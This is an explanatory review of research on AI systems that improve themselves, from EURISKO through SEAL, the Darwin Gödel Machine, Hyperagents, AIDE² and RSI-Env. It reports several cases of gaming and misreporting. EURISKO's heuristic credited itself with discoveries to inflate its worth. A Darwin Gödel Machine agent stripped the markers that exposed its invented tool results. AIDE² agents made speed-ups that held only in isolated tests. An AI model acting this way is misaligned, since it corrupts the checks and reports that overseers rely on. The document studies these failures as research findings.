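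Eurisko's best-known success was designing fleets for a war game based on *Traveller*. Lenat won a national tournament with its fleets in 1981 and again in 1982, under changed rules. Between runs, he had reviewed the program's results and steered it away from poor ideas. In his 1983 account, he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and the program 40, and said neither could have won alone. The victories don't establish that revising its heuristics made the program better at learning, because nobody ran the original heuristics for the same time with the same amount of help.

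EURISKO also produced an early case of a system exploiting its own reward. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible worth only by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of contributors. Lenat fixed this by protecting a small part of the code from modification, and most later systems have similarly prevented changes to their evaluators.

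### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Gradients can improve a learning procedure as well as a learner. Suppose a learner has a single weight θ, which starts at 4, and its error is θ². The gradient is 2θ, or 8. With a step size η of 0.1, one step takes θ to 3.2 and the error from 16 to 10.24. The derivative of this new error with respect to η is −2 × 3.2 × 8, or −51.2, so a larger step size would have reduced the error further. A gradient step on η with a rate of 0.001 raises it to about 0.151. With this new step size, a fresh learner that starts at 4 reaches an error of 7.79 in one step. Both learners had the same start and budget, so the revised procedure passes the test.

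*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that learns a whole reinforcement learning rule instead of adjusting one number. A separate network receives a record of an agent's actions and the rewards that followed, and outputs targets that the agent's own network is trained towards. Many agents learn from these targets in different games, while an outer training process adjusts the target-setting network so that the agents earn more reward.

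Oh and colleagues also left open the meaning of some of the agents' predictions. They found that these came to identify important events in the near future, such as large rewards, although the researchers had not specified that the rule should use such predictions.

Disco57 is the version of the rule that the outer process trained on 57 Atari games. According to davidlxu's notes on the paper (2026), it scored 13.86 on Atari, where 1 is roughly a human player's score, and beat earlier rules designed by people. It also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, games that were not part of its training. A version trained on a more varied set of environments did better still.

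This is good evidence that a learning procedure can improve without a teacher who already has a better one. New agents can use the rule to learn new games, so the gain isn't just skill at the old ones. But an outer process revised the rule, rather than the rule revising itself. DeepMind's researchers designed that process, which stayed the same throughout and used rewards from the games.

### Training notes that a model writes for itself

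A language model can influence its own training by choosing what to train on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe SEAL, a method with two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a set of notes on what the passage implies. A standard algorithm trains the model on these notes, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model learns to write the kind of notes that led to the best answers.

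Zweiger and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
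| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The most useful comparison is between the model's notes before and after the outer loop. The passages and the inner algorithm are the same, so the gains of 7.3 and 2.8 points come close to passing the test. The trained model's notes also did slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model that was not trained on what helps Qwen learn. Part of the improvement came from length, since asking for longer notes helped by itself, and the outer loop added a similar amount.

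In another experiment, Zweiger and colleagues gave a small Llama model a few solved examples of each visual puzzle and had it choose settings for its own training, such as the step size and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. The share of its choices that led to a right answer rose from 20 percent (8 of 40) to 72.5 percent (29 of 40). The test used eight puzzles, picked because they were known to be solvable with suitable settings. A configuration designed by people succeeded every time.

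The model controlled only a narrow part of its training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL fixes both the template for its edits and the method of updating the weights. The outer loop also needs reference questions and answers for every passage. When the model trained on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

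An agent can revise much more than its notes if it can edit the program that runs it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an ideal version in the 2000s, the Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*:

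1. The system keeps an archive of programming agents, which starts with one simple agent.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
4. The new agent takes a programming test, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The agents' harness evolved, while the language model inside them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. A harness is the code around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and organises its work. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, another programming test, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full test. Selecting the best of many agents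 on a small set of tasks exaggerates the gain.

The new features were ordinary engineering, such as replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped on a different benchmark and with a different model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent.

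Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. It improved at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that the revised agents had become better at revising. Improvement at programming can have this effect because rewriting an agent is a programming task. A system that got better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code. Even within programming, a high score need not mean that an agent's descendants will be good. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore scores whole lineages of agents, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

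In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had not used. The researchers' program detected invented results by looking for markers that the harness added whenever a tool ran. One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that added the markers. It still invented results, but the program could no longer detect them. The agent had instructions to leave the markers alone and could not see the checking code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that this kind of exploitation was more common when agents could see the checking code.

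### Rewriting the part that rewrites

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), makes that procedure editable too. Each agent contains a task part, which does the work, and a meta part, which modifies both parts. The system still keeps an archive and tests every new agent.

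The researchers evolved these agents on two tasks together, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the agents to a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. To isolate the meta part, they froze it and let it produce up to 50 new versions of the task part. The table shows the median improvement over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

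| Transferred from earlier runs | Improvement on mathematics grading | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task part only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta part only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Among experiments on agents that rewrite code, this one comes closest to passing the test. With the same starting task part and the same number of attempts, the revised meta part produced much larger gains than the original. The revisions had added a record of how each version performed and a memory for conclusions about what to try next. One stored entry contained a note that a version had become far too lenient and a plan for correcting it.

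The size of the gain is misleading, however. The initial agent scored 0 because it gave its grades in the wrong format, so a meta part that fixes the format may raise the score largely through grading ability the underlying model already had. The original meta part usually failed to fix even the format in 50 attempts.

A longer experiment suggests that the head start mostly saves time. When the meta part could keep changing, agents that started from scratch reached 0.61 after 200 rounds and those with the transferred parts reached 0.64, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that they have shown useful and transferable improvements to the improvement process, but not self-accelerating progress.

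### One research agent revises another

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI for improving agents that do AI research. An inner agent improves programs for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling problem. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a new version only if it produces better results on hidden data. Every version has the same spending limit for each task.

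In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the inner agent's average score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the outer agent accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the selection tasks did not cover.

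The original agent always worked on its best solution so far. The final agent switches among five strategies, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. Its prompt also includes a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Since the budget is a sum of money, shorter prompts can leave more of it for further attempts.

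The outer agent was Weco's production agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The main run is therefore a case of a capable agent improving a simpler one. Srikanth and colleagues then asked whether an improved agent would do better in the outer role, and called this the "ignition test". They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and compared it with the production agent. Each drove three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent:

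| Outer agent | Average final score | Steps to get near that score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent improved by AIDE² | 0.780 | About 20 |
| Weco's production agent | 0.782 | About 40 |

The improved agent may have been faster, but three runs each are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Putting the improved agent in charge did no obvious harm.

The improved agents also cheated less. On a separate set of tasks, agents had to speed up small programs used in training neural networks. A speed-up counted as cheating if it appeared in an isolated test but disappeared when the program ran inside a real training loop. Across only 38 cases, the rate fell from 55 percent (21 cases) for the original agent to 32 percent (12) for the final one, with the production agent at 39 percent (15). The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) gives 63 and 34 percent from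 Weco's first report, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Hiding the final scores from the inner agent may have helped, because a rewrite that only exploited the visible score would have been less likely to be accepted.

### Self-improvement against stronger improvers

SEAL's notes did slightly better than GPT-4.1's, but writing notes is only one way for a stronger model to help. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison by letting the improver choose its own methods. The starting system was the language model Qwen3.8-27B in a very simple harness. An improver could rewrite the harness, train the model or do both, in ten rounds of up to three hours each. In the Self condition, the Qwen system improved itself, and each new version became the improver for the next round. In the Teacher conditions, the improver was OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6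 Astra, and it didn't change between rounds.

Some runs had only a general goal, such as better reasoning, and the improver received no benchmark scores. Qu and colleagues then measured the results on science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2026), work at a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The table gives the scores most relevant to each goal, in percent:

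| Goal | Benchmark | Start | Self | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | GPQA Diamond | 65.2 | 73.2 | 60.6 | 70.7 |
| Any improvement | AIME 2026 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 65.2 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Reasoning | AIME 2026 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Using tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Knowledge | SimpleQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 82.0 |

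Self did best in four of the six rows. In other runs, the improver knew the benchmark and could ask for scores on it. In those runs, Self led on Terminal-Bench with 18.0 percent, against 13.5 for Sol and 6.7 for Astra. Sol led Self on AIME by 70 to 60. On SimpleQA, Self scored 65.6 percent, far below its starting score and below both Teachers.

Several of these differences are small. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so the rise from 12.4 to 14.6 percent means two more tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The AIME has 30 problems, and the rise from 53.3 to 56.7 percent means three more correct answers in 90 attempts. Each score comes from a single improvement run. Among the runs without benchmark feedback, the Self runs targeting tool use and knowledge had the largest AIME gains, 16.7 and 13.4 points, while the Self run targeting reasoning had no gain. That pattern is hard to explain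 if the improvers were reliably achieving their goals.

Most changes did not help overall. Across the 12 runs without benchmark feedback, 18 of the 48 scores rose, 25 fell and five stayed the same, although the improvers had instructions to preserve existing abilities. The run that raised SimpleQA to 88 percent lowered GPQA Diamond from 65.2 to 53.0 percent. One reason may be that the system accepted any new version that ran properly, whether or not it was better.

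The stronger models also used little of the 30 hours available to them:

| Improver | Hours used | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 24.9–29.0 | 161–454 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2–1.3 | 205–279 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.9–7.0 | 597–902 |

Qu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the stronger models did not consistently do better. In three of its four runs, Sol replaced the harness in all ten rounds, which left about seven minutes per round to design and test a change. But time is an imperfect measure of effort, since Sol made about as many tool calls as Self, and Astra made more than either.

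The Teachers also never changed the model's weights in these runs, so they did not pass on their knowledge through training. Earlier experiments suggest that doing so could have made a large difference. In those experiments, a Qwen model learned far more from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions than from verdicts on its own solutions. RSI-Env therefore shows only that a stronger model is not automatically a better improver when it chooses its own methods, not that a stronger teacher is useless.

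The comparison also does not establish that Qwen became better at making improvements. In the run with an open goal, the system accepted only one new version in 29 hours, so the original system had produced the entire gain. The knowledge run is the clearest example of continued improvement. A new harness raised SimpleQA from 82 to 85 percent, and the system with that harness then wrote 48 training examples, which raised it to 88 percent. Qu and colleagues did not include a condition in which the original Qwen system attempted the second step, so the run does not show whether the new harness made the second gain possible.

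### What people still supplied

Every one of these systems leaves a large part of the process outside its own control:

| System | What it could revise | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics | Protected code, with Lenat selecting among results |
| Learned reinforcement-learning rule | How agents learn from rewards | Games, rewards and outer training process |
| SEAL | Training notes or settings | Reference answers, format of edits and update method |
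| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language model, tests and choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and how it revises that code | Language model, tests and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |
| AIDE² | The inner agent's code | Both language models, tasks, budgets and rule for accepting changes |
| RSI-Env | Model weights and harness | Goals, computers, training service and final evaluation |

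People set the goal and defined success in all seven. They also paid for the computation, which limits how many changes a system can try. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Srikanth and colleagues could not afford enough runs to get a conclusive result from their ignition test.

Keeping the evaluator fixed makes results comparable and makes it harder for a system to raise its score without doing better. EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine both did this when they could alter something the score depended on. But a fixed evaluator also limits the system to improvements that the evaluator detects. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Hao Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

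### Research inside an AI company

AI companies use their models to develop the next ones, on a much larger scale than any of these experiments. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software as of May 2026. Anthropic wrote that the main part of research Claude could not yet take over was choosing which problems matter.

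The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose writing code took half of a project's time, and Claude did 80 percent of that instantly while everything else took as long as before. The project would take 60 percent as long, making it about 1.67 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller if people spend time checking Claude's code, or larger if Claude also speeds up the rest of the work. Even a large increase in speed would not by itself show that each model is better than the last at improving its successor. To test that, Anthropic would have to give an older and a newer Claude the same research problem, computers and amount of human help, and compare the models that resulted.
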